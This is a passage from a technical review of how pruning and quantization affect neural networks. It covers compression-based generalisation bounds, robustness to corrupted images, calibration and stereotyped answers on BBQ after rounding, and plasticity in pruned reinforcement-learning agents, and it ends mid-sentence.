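They had to solve three problems. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so they counted whole documents as the independent examples. Prediction loss has no upper limit, so they mixed a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. With a 1% mixture and 50,000 possible tokens, no token's probability can fall below one in 5 million, which caps the loss at about 15.4. Finally, they needed very short descriptions of the model, so they trained a small set of numbers and used a fixed random recipe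 to expand them into changes to all the weights. A description then needs only those numbers and the recipe.

According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), later researchers got the best bounds for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight by rounding the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ. Qiu and colleagues then found a much shorter description of a model, which records how to repeat the training instead of recording the weights.

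Their method uses a student model and a teacher model that start out identical. The teacher trains on real data. At each step the student generates a numbered series of possible training batches, and the teacher's probabilities determine which one to accept. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only its number. Anyone with the starting weights, the random seed and the list of numbers can repeat the process and end up with exactly the same student. The code length is approximately

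$$L\approx\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)$$

where $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution over batches at step $t$, $P_t$ is the student's, and the divergence is in bits. If the two agree, a step costs very little, however many weights they have and however unpredictable the text is.

For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code came to roughly 1 bit per weight. The corresponding bound on prediction loss adds two terms to the training loss:

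$$\text{true loss}\le\text{training loss}+C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,\qquad C\approx\frac{L\ln2}{D}$$

Here $V$ is the number of possible tokens, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $\Sigma$ depends on how much the loss varies. Strictly speaking, the bound applies to a smoothed version of the model. With 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the first added term is 1.50 at 4 bits per weight and 0.38 at 1 bit. The number of weights cancels out, so a larger model gets a better guarantee only if it has a lower training loss or needs fewer bits per weight.

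In one test, Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 2 billion characters of text. The guaranteed loss per character fell from 1.51 for a model with 1.7 million weights to 1.38 for one with 247 million. Random guessing among the 96 characters would give 4.56. When they trained models on 20 tokens per weight, the bits needed per weight also fell steadily with size, except among the smallest models. If that trend continued indefinitely, the gap between training loss and guaranteed loss would vanish, but the largest models tested had only about a billion weights.

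The code also grew when a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Training loss kept falling, but the guarantee was best after about one pass through the data, as one would expect if later passes mostly added memorisation.

### Training as a form of lossy compression

The idea that good learners discard detail also applies to a model's internal states. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, treat training itself as lossy compression, like making an MP3 by removing sounds that people can't hear. They used two measures of the information in a model's internal states, $Z$:

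- Complexity, $I(X;Z)$, is how much the states reveal about the input text, $X$.
- Expressivity, $I(Y;Z)$, is how much they reveal about the text that follows, $Y$.

The ratio of expressivity to complexity approaches 1 when the states keep only information that helps with prediction. In OLMo2 7B, an open model with published training snapshots, expressivity rose first, then complexity fell for most of training and the ratio moved towards 1.

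Across 47 open models, those with a higher ratio tended to have better average scores on six benchmarks (correlation 0.52). Expressivity alone had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08), so the better models differed mainly in keeping less irrelevant detail. Conklin explains in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that discarding incidental detail might help with new inputs because it gives similar inputs similar internal states, so a model can treat an unfamiliar prompt much like familiar ones.

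This evidence concerns information in the internal states and doesn't show that removing weights improves them. The comparison of model sizes instead suggests that a network may need many weights to learn a compact representation. The 7- and 32-billion-weight OLMo2 models both approached the limit, while the 1-billion-weight model drifted slowly away from it later in training. The correlations also come from models with different training data and methods, and Conklin and colleagues cite earlier work on smaller networks suggesting that this kind of compression isn't always necessary for generalisation.

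### What the guarantees leave out

A model can be compressible even if no one has compressed it. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model with billions of weights trained on only a few data points. A short description of its training would reproduce it exactly, yet its weights are typically not sparse, and the model may stop working if they are heavily rounded. They also found that eight models whose predictions were averaged needed a shorter code than a single model to reach the same loss, despite having eight times as many weights.

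The decoded student has all its weights, so requential coding doesn't make a model small enough to fit on a phone. Decoding takes about as much computation as training, and the encoder's search grows exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student. Qiu and colleagues use the code mainly to measure how simple a model is. Their results therefore support the idea that large models can generalise well when they have learned something simple, but they don't show that deleting half of such a model's weights would make it generalise better.

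The Occam bound also starts from the training error of the compressed model, which may be higher than the original's. Suppose the original network has a training error of 5% and a description of 200,000 bits, which adds a penalty of 26 percentage points. The bound then limits its true error to 31%. Coarser rounding cuts the description to 50,000 bits and the penalty to 13 points, but raises the training error to 20%, so the limit rises to 33%. These are only upper limits, and the true errors could be 6% and 21%. The guarantee from requential coding similarly applies to the student, not to the teacher it learned from.

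Finally, the guarantee applies only to the average error on new data from the same source as the training data. If a model went from getting every example right to getting every example wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the data, its overall error would rise by only one percentage point. The bound therefore offers little protection against losses on rare examples, and none when the source changes. Conklin makes a similar point about MP3s, which are designed for human hearing and would probably lose everything of interest in a recording of a dog whistle.

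### Why pruned classifiers sometimes score higher

Early work on pruning, including Hassibi and Stork's, attributed better test results to having fewer weights. But gradual pruning also trains the network for much longer. In a 2022 study of image classifiers, Jin and colleagues tested the early explanation by separating the effect of removing weights from that of longer training.

The procedure removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, trained the network again on nearly the full original schedule, and repeated. After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights were left, and the network had trained for about ten times as long as the original. Comparing it with the original therefore can't show whether removing weights or training longer helped.

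To find out, Jin and colleagues trained unpruned networks for just as long, and also trained narrower networks for the normal time. They ran both comparisons on ordinary data and on their data with deliberately false labels:

| Treatment | Ordinary labels, compared with pruning | Some false labels, compared with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training, all weights kept | As good or better | Worse in 9 of 13 tests |
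| Normal training, narrower network | Worse in 4 of 5 tests | Similar, at most 2.1 points worse |

On ordinary data, the benefit came from the extra training. The pruned and unpruned versions of VGG-16, an image classifier, had indistinguishable test accuracy as long as the pruned one kept more than 1% of its weights. With false labels, removing weights also helped. After equally long training, the unpruned VGG-16 had 3.6 to 34.2 percentage points more test error than the pruned one, because it had enough capacity to memorise the false labels.

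These results don't carry over easily to one-shot pruning of language models. Wanda and SparseGPT include no further training, which was what helped most on ordinary data. There may also be less memorisation to remove. Qiu and colleagues point out that modern models typically train on far less data than their weights could store. A language model can still memorise particular passages, but that is different from fitting nearly every label in the training set, as a small classifier can.

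### When pruning makes overfitting worse

Even with false labels in the training data, a little pruning can do more harm than none. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, gradually pruned image classifiers after changing 20%, 40% or 80% of the training labels. As sparsity increased, test accuracy usually fell, then rose, and then fell again. He and colleagues divide the curve into four phases:

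| Phase | Fit to the training labels | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Nearly unchanged | Close to the original |
| Critical | Still high, but about to fall | Falls, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | Lower | Rises substantially |
| Collapsed | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

Fitting a curve to data points gives a rough idea of why this happens. A curve with just enough adjustable numbers to pass through every point has to bend sharply to reach any that are wrong, which makes its predictions between points worse. With many more adjustable numbers, many curves pass through all the points, and training may find a smoother one. With fewer, the curve has to miss some points, and it can follow the general trend while ignoring the wrong ones. In the critical phase, a pruned network has only just enough capacity to fit the false labels. In the sweet phase, it has too little capacity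 to fit them but can still learn the main patterns, until further pruning makes it lose those too.

He and colleagues propose a more specific explanation based on how far the weights move during training:

$$D=\lVert w_{\text{start}}-w_{\text{end}}\rVert_2$$

Earlier studies had found that a network's weights generally have to move far from their starting values for it to memorise false labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this distance peaked at about the sparsity where test accuracy was lowest, and fell as accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the distance had no clear peak, so it at best partly explains the changes in accuracy.

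They also tested the popular idea that pruning helps by leading training to a "flat" minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They restored the pruned weights at zero and continued training at a low learning rate. If the pruned network had settled in a flat region, it should have stayed nearby. Instead, it quickly moved away and overfitted the false labels.

The double descent appeared with several pruning methods, even random removal of weights. But it did not appear clearly without false labels, and it was measured at the end of training. When He and colleagues instead took each network's best test accuracy from any point in training, accuracy generally rose with sparsity into the early part of the sweet phase, with only a slight dip in the critical phase. Stopping training at the right moment can therefore avoid much of the damage.

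This is consistent with the improvements Jin and colleagues found under label noise, because they reported results at the sparsity with the best validation error. In experiments by He and colleagues, the sweet phase generally began above 90% sparsity. A developer who prunes a noisy-label classifier only moderately could end up in the critical phase and make generalisation worse.

### Pruning and corrupted images

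Better accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't guarantee better accuracy on blurred or noisy ones. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured the difference by asking how far they could prune a network before its error rose by more than half a percentage point. They call this the prune potential. They compared clean images with images altered by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, pruning either individual weights or whole filters, which are groups of weights that detect a pattern in an image:

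| Network and image set | Weights, clean | Weights, corrupted | Filters, clean | Filters, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |

VGG16 needed only 2% of its weights on clean images but an average of 19.1%, nearly ten times as many, on corrupted ones. For some kinds of noise, ResNet20's prune potential (the share of weights that can be removed without a meaningful loss of accuracy) was close to zero. WRN16-8 lost little when individual weights were pruned, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the network.

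The extra errors were fewer than one might expect from these percentages. Corrupted images raise the error of any network, so Liebenwein and colleagues compared that increase before and after pruning. For ResNet20, the increase was at most about 2 percentage points larger after they removed weights and 3 points larger after they removed filters.

Liebenwein and colleagues reduced the problem by adding nine kinds of corruption to the training images. When tested on other kinds, ResNet20 regained a prune potential of around 85%, although the figure was still much lower for some corruptions. The test corruptions were of the same broad types as those in training, so this doesn't show that the network could handle something entirely different. They advise pruning fully only if the training data cover all the changes the network will encounter, and not pruning at all if unexpected changes are likely.

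Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argue that the choice of method explains much of the damage. They compared six methods on five networks at 50–95% sparsity, using CIFAR-10 and 15 kinds of corruption:

- *Traditional pruning.* Pruning once and then fine-tuning, or pruning gradually during training, reduced accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity. An earlier experiment by Hooker and colleagues, in which pruned networks did very badly on impulse noise, used the gradual method.
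- *Rewinding.* After each round of pruning, these methods restart the training schedule, and one of them also resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training. They moderately improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.
- *Pruning at initialisation.* These methods start with random weights and never train them. They search for a set of connections that already works well when the others are removed. This gave the largest gains on corrupted images, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean ones.

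The last group shows that a very sparse network can be robust, but it has little bearing on what a trained model loses, because there is no trained model to compress. The gains from rewinding are more relevant, but rewinding also involves much more training, and Diffenderfer and colleagues don't report results for original networks trained for as long. The results of Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra training could account for some of the gain.

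Extra training can't be the full explanation, though, because Liebenwein and colleagues also repeated the original training schedule after each round of pruning, and their networks still lost robustness. The two studies used different networks and different criteria for success. If pruning raised accuracy by 3 points on ten kinds of corruption and lowered it by 4 points on the other five, the average would rise by about 0.7 points, which would count as a gain under the measure used in *A Winning Hand*. But the losses on those five would exceed the half-point limit used in *Lost in Pruning*.

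Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, pruned trained networks and then fine-tuned them. This is close to the method that did worst in *A Winning Hand*, but they found no harm to accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over all types and severities of corruption. Broadly similar pruning methods can therefore give different results, so a developer can't infer robustness from the method's name.

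### Quantized models and changes of style

Recent studies of quantization also disagree about noise. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) tested vision-language models, which connect images with text. Quantization made them more resilient to noise, blur and weather effects, but less accurate on unusual photographs, drawings and other unfamiliar styles. The paper attributes both effects to coarse weights, which can't represent very fine detail. Losing that detail helps if it is mostly noise, but hurts if the model needs it to recognise an object in an unfamiliar form.

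*Recti-Q* (2026) reports that vision models rounded to 4 bits after training did worse on both kinds of input, even though their standard test scores looked fine. Its corruption results are selected worst cases, so they show that large losses can occur but not how common they are. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which lower precision made image classifiers less resistant to natural corruptions but more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause a mistake.

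The evidence on changes of style is more consistent. Both *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* and *Recti-Q* report that quantized models lose accuracy when the style of an image changes but its subject stays the same. These are only two studies, but a change of style tests generalisation better than added noise does, because the model has to recognise a familiar object in a form that was rare in its training data.

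All of these robustness experiments used image or vision-language models. A language model doesn't encounter blur or snow, and its closest equivalent to a change of style may be a different language, dialect or subject. Lithuanian reading accuracy fell sharply after pruning with English calibration text, which suggests that such changes can matter a great deal. But the original models had already learned Lithuanian, so that result shows the loss of an existing ability. A more direct test of generalisation would be to give an original model and its compressed copy text unlike anything in their training data, and check whether the gap in performance between them grows.

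## Guessing, overconfidence and drift towards common answers

Whether a compressed model is dogmatic as well as brittle depends largely on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. Researchers have found some evidence that compressed language models guess more, favour common answers and stay confident as their accuracy falls. Much of this evidence also fits the simpler explanation that damage makes the answers more random.

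### Fewer "unknown" answers at 3 bits

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested whether rounding makes a model less likely to withhold judgement. They chose 12,148 questions from BBQ, a social bias benchmark built from short passages about people from different groups. In these questions, the passage leaves out the fact needed to answer. In a made-up example, a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old start the same computer course, and the question is which of them found it hard. The model can pick the person a stereotype would suggest, the other person, or "unknown", which is always correct for these questions.

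They tested three chat models at 16 bits and after rounding to 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. They asked every question five times with a little randomness in the sampling, for a total of 911,100 answers. These are the average shares across the three models, with the last row found by subtraction:

| Answer | Original | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|
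| "Unknown" | 0.764 | 0.631 |
| The stereotyped person | 0.175 | 0.242 |
| The other person | 0.061 | 0.127 |

The 3-bit models withheld judgement less often, so in this sense heavy rounding did make them more dogmatic. To see where the change began, Rath and Maliakkal took the questions on which the original never gave the stereotyped answer in five tries. They then counted how many drew that answer at least once after rounding:

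| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | Rise at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Most of the change came between 4 and 3 bits. The smallest figures may be partly chance, because a count that starts from zero can only go up. If the original model gave the stereotyped answer to a question 2% of the time, five tries would usually not include it, and the next five would include it about 10% of the time even without compression. A second run of the original would have shown how often this happens, but the study doesn't report one.

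The paper presents these changes as invisible to standard metrics. According to its abstract, perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but its table gives 4.0% for Qwen and 10.5% for Phi-3.5-mini. At 3 bits, where most of the new stereotyped answers appeared, perplexity rose sharply in two of the three models, but the size of the rise was a poor predictor of which model would change most. Qwen's perplexity rose nearly three times as much as Mistral's, yet Mistral had about three times Qwen's share of newly stereotyped questions.

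### Whether the new guesses are stereotyped

Rath and Maliakkal argue that instruction tuning trained the models to answer "unknown", and that rounding removes this behavior, so the models fall back on associations from their original training text. If so, the new guesses should be mostly stereotyped.

On average they were not. The share of "unknown" answers fell by 0.133, while stereotyped answers rose by 0.067 and answers naming the other person rose by 0.066. The increase was split almost evenly between the two people, as it would be if the models had picked at random. When the original models named someone, they named the stereotyped person 74% of the time, compared with 66% for the 3-bit models.

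Random damage alone comes close to reproducing these totals. Suppose rounding replaced 31% of the original's answers with a random pick from the three options:

| Answer | 3-bit models | Original with 31% random picks |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| The stereotyped person | 0.242 | 0.224 |
| The other person | 0.127 | 0.145 |

The real models gave stereotyped answers about 2 percentage points more often than this, so at most a small part of the change needs a special explanation.

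I don't think the totals rule out the stereotype reading, though, because different changes in individual answers can produce the same totals. Suppose 100 questions start with 76 "unknown" answers, 18 stereotyped answers and 6 naming the other person, and end with 63, 25 and 12. The 13 lost "unknown" answers could have split 7 to 6 between the stereotyped answer and the other person. Or 12 could have become stereotyped and 1 could have named the other person, while 5 stereotyped answers switched to the other person. Some answers did move away from stereotypes. On questions where the original model nearly always gave the stereotyped answer, the rate of stereotyped answers fell from 0.958 to 0.706 at 3 bits. A table showing what each "unknown" answer became would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include one.

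The new answers were consistent. The paper's averages imply that when an answer changed at 3 bits, the model usually gave the stereotyped answer in about nine out of ten runs. But the sampling settings exaggerate consistency. At the study's low temperature (0.3), a 70–30 preference between two answers becomes roughly 94–6, so consistent answers can reflect only a slight preference.

Messier output could also explain some of the change. When a reply wasn't a clean letter, the scoring software could fall back on the first valid letter it found, and Rath and Maliakkal don't report how many replies they failed to parse at each precision. They also used plain rounding, which is cruder than GPTQ and may do more damage at 3 bits.

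The study goes further and concludes that quantization selectively damages the ability to recognise an unanswerable question. Showing that the damage is selective would require comparing this ability with others in the same models, but the only other thing the study measured was perplexity. It also left out the versions of BBQ's questions in which the passage gives the answer, so a model that replied "unknown" to everything would get a perfect score. The fall in "unknown" answers is real, but it would also occur if the models were getting worse at multiple-choice questions in general.

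### Wrong answers that lean towards the familiar

Wang and Bagci compressed or randomly damaged eight language models and found that the models' errors favoured common answers. If damage only made answers more random, the errors would be spread evenly over the wrong options. When damaged models chose the wrong capital city from a list of four, 48–62% of their errors went to the wrong option that was most common in a large collection of text, compared with 33% for an even spread. Answers to yes-or-no questions also drifted towards whichever of the two was more common.

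The 48–62% would result if 22–43% of errors always went to the most familiar wrong option and the rest landed at random. The pull towards the familiar option is clear, but most errors would still be random.

When the models had to write the capital themselves, only 2–11% of their wrong answers named another capital on the researchers' list. In those cases, the wrong capital was usually more common than the correct one (62–100% of the time, depending on the model). Swapping one capital for a more common one therefore accounts for few of the written errors, though this count would miss an answer such as "Sydney" for Australia, because Sydney isn't a capital.

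A simple model shows why damage might have this effect. Suppose the score for each answer is the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that reflects how common the answer is:

| Answer to "capital of Australia" | From the question | From being common | Original total | Total if damage halves the first part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Sydney | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

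Halving what the model draws from the question makes Sydney the top answer, even though the model's pull towards Sydney has not grown. This fits the weakened signals that Zhou and colleagues found inside 4-bit models. No one has measured the two parts separately in a compressed model, so this explanation is only plausible.

Wang and Bagci label all of these findings exploratory, meaning that they looked for the patterns after seeing the data. They also pooled different kinds of damage, including random noise, so the percentages don't describe compression alone. An original model probably also leans towards familiar answers when it is wrong, and Wang and Bagci don't give the matching figure for the originals' errors on capitals, so it is hard to say how much of the lean comes from the damage. The drift is better supported than the claim about stereotypes, because it appears in all eight models,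 but its size after ordinary 4-bit rounding is unknown.

### Measuring confidence

For the remaining sense of "dogmatic", researchers compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, counting each band by its number of answers:

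$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl\lvert\,\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr\rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in band $m$ and $n$ is the total. Take 100 answers in two bands:

| Band | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Low | 40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. The model is overconfident in the high-confidence band and underconfident in the low one, but the formula uses only the size of each gap. Calibration error can therefore rise because a model has become underconfident, and only overconfidence counts as dogmatism.

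Compression could make a model underconfident by weakening its signals, or overconfident by adding noise. For example, a well-calibrated model that scores its preferred option 1 point above the other on a two-option test has 73% confidence and is right 73% of the time. If damage halves that lead, confidence falls to 62% but the model's choices stay the same, so it becomes underconfident. If the damage instead adds 2 to the lead or subtracts 2 from it at random, half the time the lead grows to 3 and the model keeps its choice with 95% confidence. The other half, it switches to the other option with 73% confidence. Average confidence rises to 84%, while accuracy drops to 50%.

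### What happens to confidence after compression

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, rounded models from four families to 4 bits with GPTQ and tested them on six sets of commonsense questions. These are their results for models of about 7 billion weights on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text:

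| Model | Average confidence | Confidence when wrong | Probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 96.3% → 96.3% | 95.6% → 95.6% | 46.2% → 45.2% |
| OPT | 96.5% → 96.5% | 95.6% → 95.6% | 50.4% → 49.8% |
| Mistral | 96.9% → 96.9% | 95.0% → 95.1% | 61.1% → 59.7% |
| LLaMA | 96.8% → 96.5% | 95.3% → 95.1% | 56.8% → 53.7% |

The last column is close to accuracy, because these models put nearly all the probability on a single option. (LLaMA's accuracy before rounding was 56.9%.) So after rounding, the models were right a little less often but about as confident, which is the pattern that would count as dogmatic. But the original models' confidence already exceeded their accuracy by 36–50 points on this test, and rounding added only 1–3 points, which someone using the 4-bit versions would hardly notice.

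HellaSwag was also one of the worse cases, with LLaMA's calibration error rising by 4.07 points from 37.8. LLaMA's error fell by 0.58 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Mistral's error rose by 0.83 points on easy science questions and fell by 0.08 on a test of story endings. Proskurina and colleagues describe the general trend as an increase, but many of the changes are too small to matter in practice.

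Removing whole layers does more harm. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models with 32 or 36 layers each. By their count, confidence calibration got worse in 31 of 40 combinations of model and test. The decline was most consistent in question answering, at 14 of 15 combinations.

Their tables also allow a rough check on which way the models erred. If a model is overconfident in every band, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. If it is underconfident in every band, the average equals accuracy minus the error. Applying whichever seems to fit gives:

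| Model and test | Layers removed | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, hard science questions | 0 | 43.4% | 0.366 | 80% |
| | 16 | 36.5% | 0.436 | 80% |
| Mistral 7B, hard science questions | 0 | 50.4% | 0.313 | 82% |
| | 16 | 37.3% | 0.413 | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, film reviews | 0 | 85.8% | 0.226 | 63% |
| | 3 | 73.5% | 0.085 | 65% |

On the science questions, confidence barely changed as accuracy fell, so these models did become more overconfident. With 16 layers removed, Mistral answered 37% of the four-option questions correctly, with an average confidence of nearly 80%. The original model was already overconfident by more than 30 percentage points, and pruning added another 10.

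The film reviews show that calibration error can fall without the model improving. The original Mistral got 86% of them right, so overconfidence could explain at most 14 points of its 23-point calibration error, and it must have been underconfident on many reviews. Removing three layers cut this error by more than half, probably because accuracy dropped towards a confidence that was already too low. The improvement was clearer on a sentiment test on tweets, where removing 13 layers raised Mistral's accuracy from 45.7% to 58.6% and cut its calibration error from 19.5 points to 0.9.

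Calibration also improved for the two Qwen models on sentiment tests, where Tropeano and colleagues suggest that confidence and accuracy fell together. More generally, they report that average confidence tends to drop as layers are removed. Pruned models still count as overconfident when their accuracy drops faster than their confidence.

Wang and Bagci likewise found that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy in damaged models. Their detailed example is a Qwen model with random noise added to its weights. That kind of damage should produce overconfidence, so the example is weaker evidence about pruning or careful rounding.

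### Pruned image classifiers with better calibration

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from the study of corrupted image classification discussed earlier, in which Mitra and colleagues also measured calibration error as they pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10. Removing individual weights lowered the error at every level they tried, up to 70% sparsity. When they removed whole filters or channels, the error stayed level or fell until 40–50% was gone, and didn't rise much after that.

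Pruning didn't make calibration worse on corrupted images either. Severe corruption raised calibration error several-fold in both the original and pruned networks, so it affected calibration far more than pruning did.

However, the pruned networks received 40 extra passes through the training data after pruning, on top of the original 160, and the unpruned networks did not. The benefit might come from this retraining. Tropeano and colleagues removed layers without retraining, which may partly explain why the two results differ, although the networks and tasks were also very different.

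Overconfidence is also easier to fix than lost knowledge. A standard method, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by one number, chosen using questions with known answers. If a model scores two options 2 and 0, its confidence in the first is 88%. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers that to 73% and leaves the choice unchanged. Proskurina and colleagues propose adding this step to quantization but didn't test it. Temperature scaling would help only where the model's confidence is consistently too high or consistently too low, and it can't restore a right answer that compression has removed.

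### How overconfidence can hide damage

Compression can look safer than it is when the original model is overconfident. In *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021) rounded image classifiers more and more coarsely and recorded which predictions changed. Predictions with low confidence changed first, as they do in language models.

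How much accuracy a network loses when rounding changes its predictions depends on how many of those predictions were right. Suppose rounding changes 100 predictions, each made with 40% confidence. In a well-calibrated network, 40 of them were right, and all 40 become wrong. In an overconfident network, only 25 might have been right, so at most 25 can become wrong, and more wrong predictions could become right. The overconfident network will seem to tolerate compression better, even though the same number of predictions changed in both.

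Xia and colleagues found signs of this in two networks. The more overconfident one, trained on small photographs in 100 categories, lost less accuracy for each changed prediction once rounding began to affect predictions with confidence above 50%. They caution that the two networks aren't directly comparable, because rounding may disturb each by a different amount. If the pattern holds, training a network to be better calibrated could make its accuracy more sensitive to rounding. Correcting the confidence after training, as temperature scaling does, would avoid this problem.

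### Whether compressed models respond to evidence

Being "dogmatic" in the everyday sense is perhaps closest to ignoring evidence. A model's weights don't change while it answers a prompt, but its answer should change when the prompt contains new information. No one seems to have tested directly whether compression makes the model less likely to do this.

Such a test would ask a question, record the probability of an answer, add a piece of evidence and record the probability again. In terms of odds, the evidence should multiply whatever the model started with:

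$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\text{strength of the evidence}$$

Suppose a passage raises the probability that the original model gives to an answer from 20% to 80%. The odds go from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. If the compressed model also starts at 20% but only reaches 50%, its odds have grown by a factor of 4, which is half as far on a logarithmic scale. Repeating this with weak, strong and irrelevant evidence would show whether compression makes a model respond too little to evidence, too much, or erratically.

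Existing experiments cover only part of this. Jin and colleagues found that pruned models kept using answers stated in the prompt, even false ones, after losing many stored facts. If anything, this counts against stubbornness, since a model that has lost knowledge may have less that conflicts with the prompt. But the passages in these tests state the answer outright, so the tests can't show whether a compressed model gives weak evidence less weight than strong evidence, or keeps its answer when the new text is irrelevant.

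The BBQ questions that Rath and Maliakkal left out would be a good place to start. They add the missing fact to the same kinds of passage, and sometimes that fact goes against the stereotype. A compressed model would be dogmatic in the ordinary sense if it moved from "unknown" to the right person less often than the original model did, and failed most when the right answer went against the stereotype.

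## Whether a compressed network can relearn and adapt

Developers often train a compressed model further, to repair the damage or to teach it something new. If compression makes that training less effective, the model is dogmatic in the fourth sense, meaning it is less able to learn. The effect of compression on learning depends on whether developers prune a network while it is still learning, prune a finished network and then retrain it, or train at low precision from the start.

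### What plasticity is and how to measure it

Plasticity is a network's ability to improve from its current state when the learning signal changes. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) distinguishes plasticity from forgetting, the loss of things learned earlier. A network could remember everything and still be unable to learn anything new. The paper also distinguishes plasticity from structural plasticity, the ability to add or remove units during training, because a new unit helps only if the network learns to use it.

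Researchers can directly test whether a compressed network can adapt by training it on a changed task. For example, they can shuffle an image classifier's labels, so that photographs of apples are now labeled "bicycle", and measure how fast accuracy recovers.

Testing how well a compressed network relearns requires comparing it with both the original network and a fresh network of the compressed size. Suppose that after the same retraining, the original reaches 75% accuracy and the pruned copy reaches 60%. The gap might exist only because the copy has fewer weights. Training a fresh network of the copy's size on the same data helps to check this. The inherited weights helped the copy learn if the fresh network reaches only 50%, and hindered it if the fresh network reaches 70%.

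Many studies rely on indirect signs instead. One is the share of dormant units, which hardly ever activate. Another is effective rank, which measures how many directions a network's internal states really use. In one version,

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction $i$. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. These signs can mislead. When Lillo and Cheney added units to the last layers of an image classifier, effective rank ended up lower than in an ordinary network, yet a simple test could read the categories from its internal states more accurately (57.0% against 55.1%).

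### Pruning during training

Plasticity matters most in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In value-based methods, a network estimates the future reward of each action and trains towards targets that depend partly on its own earlier estimates. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations and its targets shift, so the network has to keep revising what it learned.

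Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024) tested gradual pruning on agents that play Atari games, in a paper titled *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*. They removed the smallest weights between 20% and 80% of the way through training, on the schedule

$$s=s_{\text{final}}\bigl(1-(1-u)^3\bigr)$$

where $u$ runs from 0 to 1 over the pruning period. With a final sparsity of 95%, the network is already 83% sparse halfway through, which leaves it plenty of time to adjust.

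On 15 games, with networks three times the standard width, agents at 90% and 95% sparsity scored 33% higher than unpruned agents, and those at 99% sparsity matched the unpruned agents. Widening the networks improved the pruned agents but made the unpruned ones worse. Both groups played for the same amount of time, so the difference can't be due to longer training, which accounted for much of the benefit of pruning in image classifiers.

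Pruning did little for one of the two main agents when that agent used an older network design. It did not help when agents had only 100,000 steps of play to learn from, and it clearly helped on only two of five simulated movement tasks. With more weight updates per step of play, the pruned agents still scored higher than the unpruned ones, but their scores fell faster.

One experiment bears on whether a network stays adaptable after pruning. Obando-Ceron and colleagues completed the pruning within the first 32 million frames of a 100-million-frame run, and the agent continued to perform well for the rest of the run. But when they reset the remaining connections to their starting values and trained the network again, the agent did worse than both the original pruned agent and the unpruned one. The benefit seems to come from pruning the network as it learns rather than from its smaller final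 size.

A proposed cause is less interference between gradients. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to improve on example A, the loss on example B changes by about

$$\Delta L_B\approx-\eta\,g_A^{\top}g_B$$

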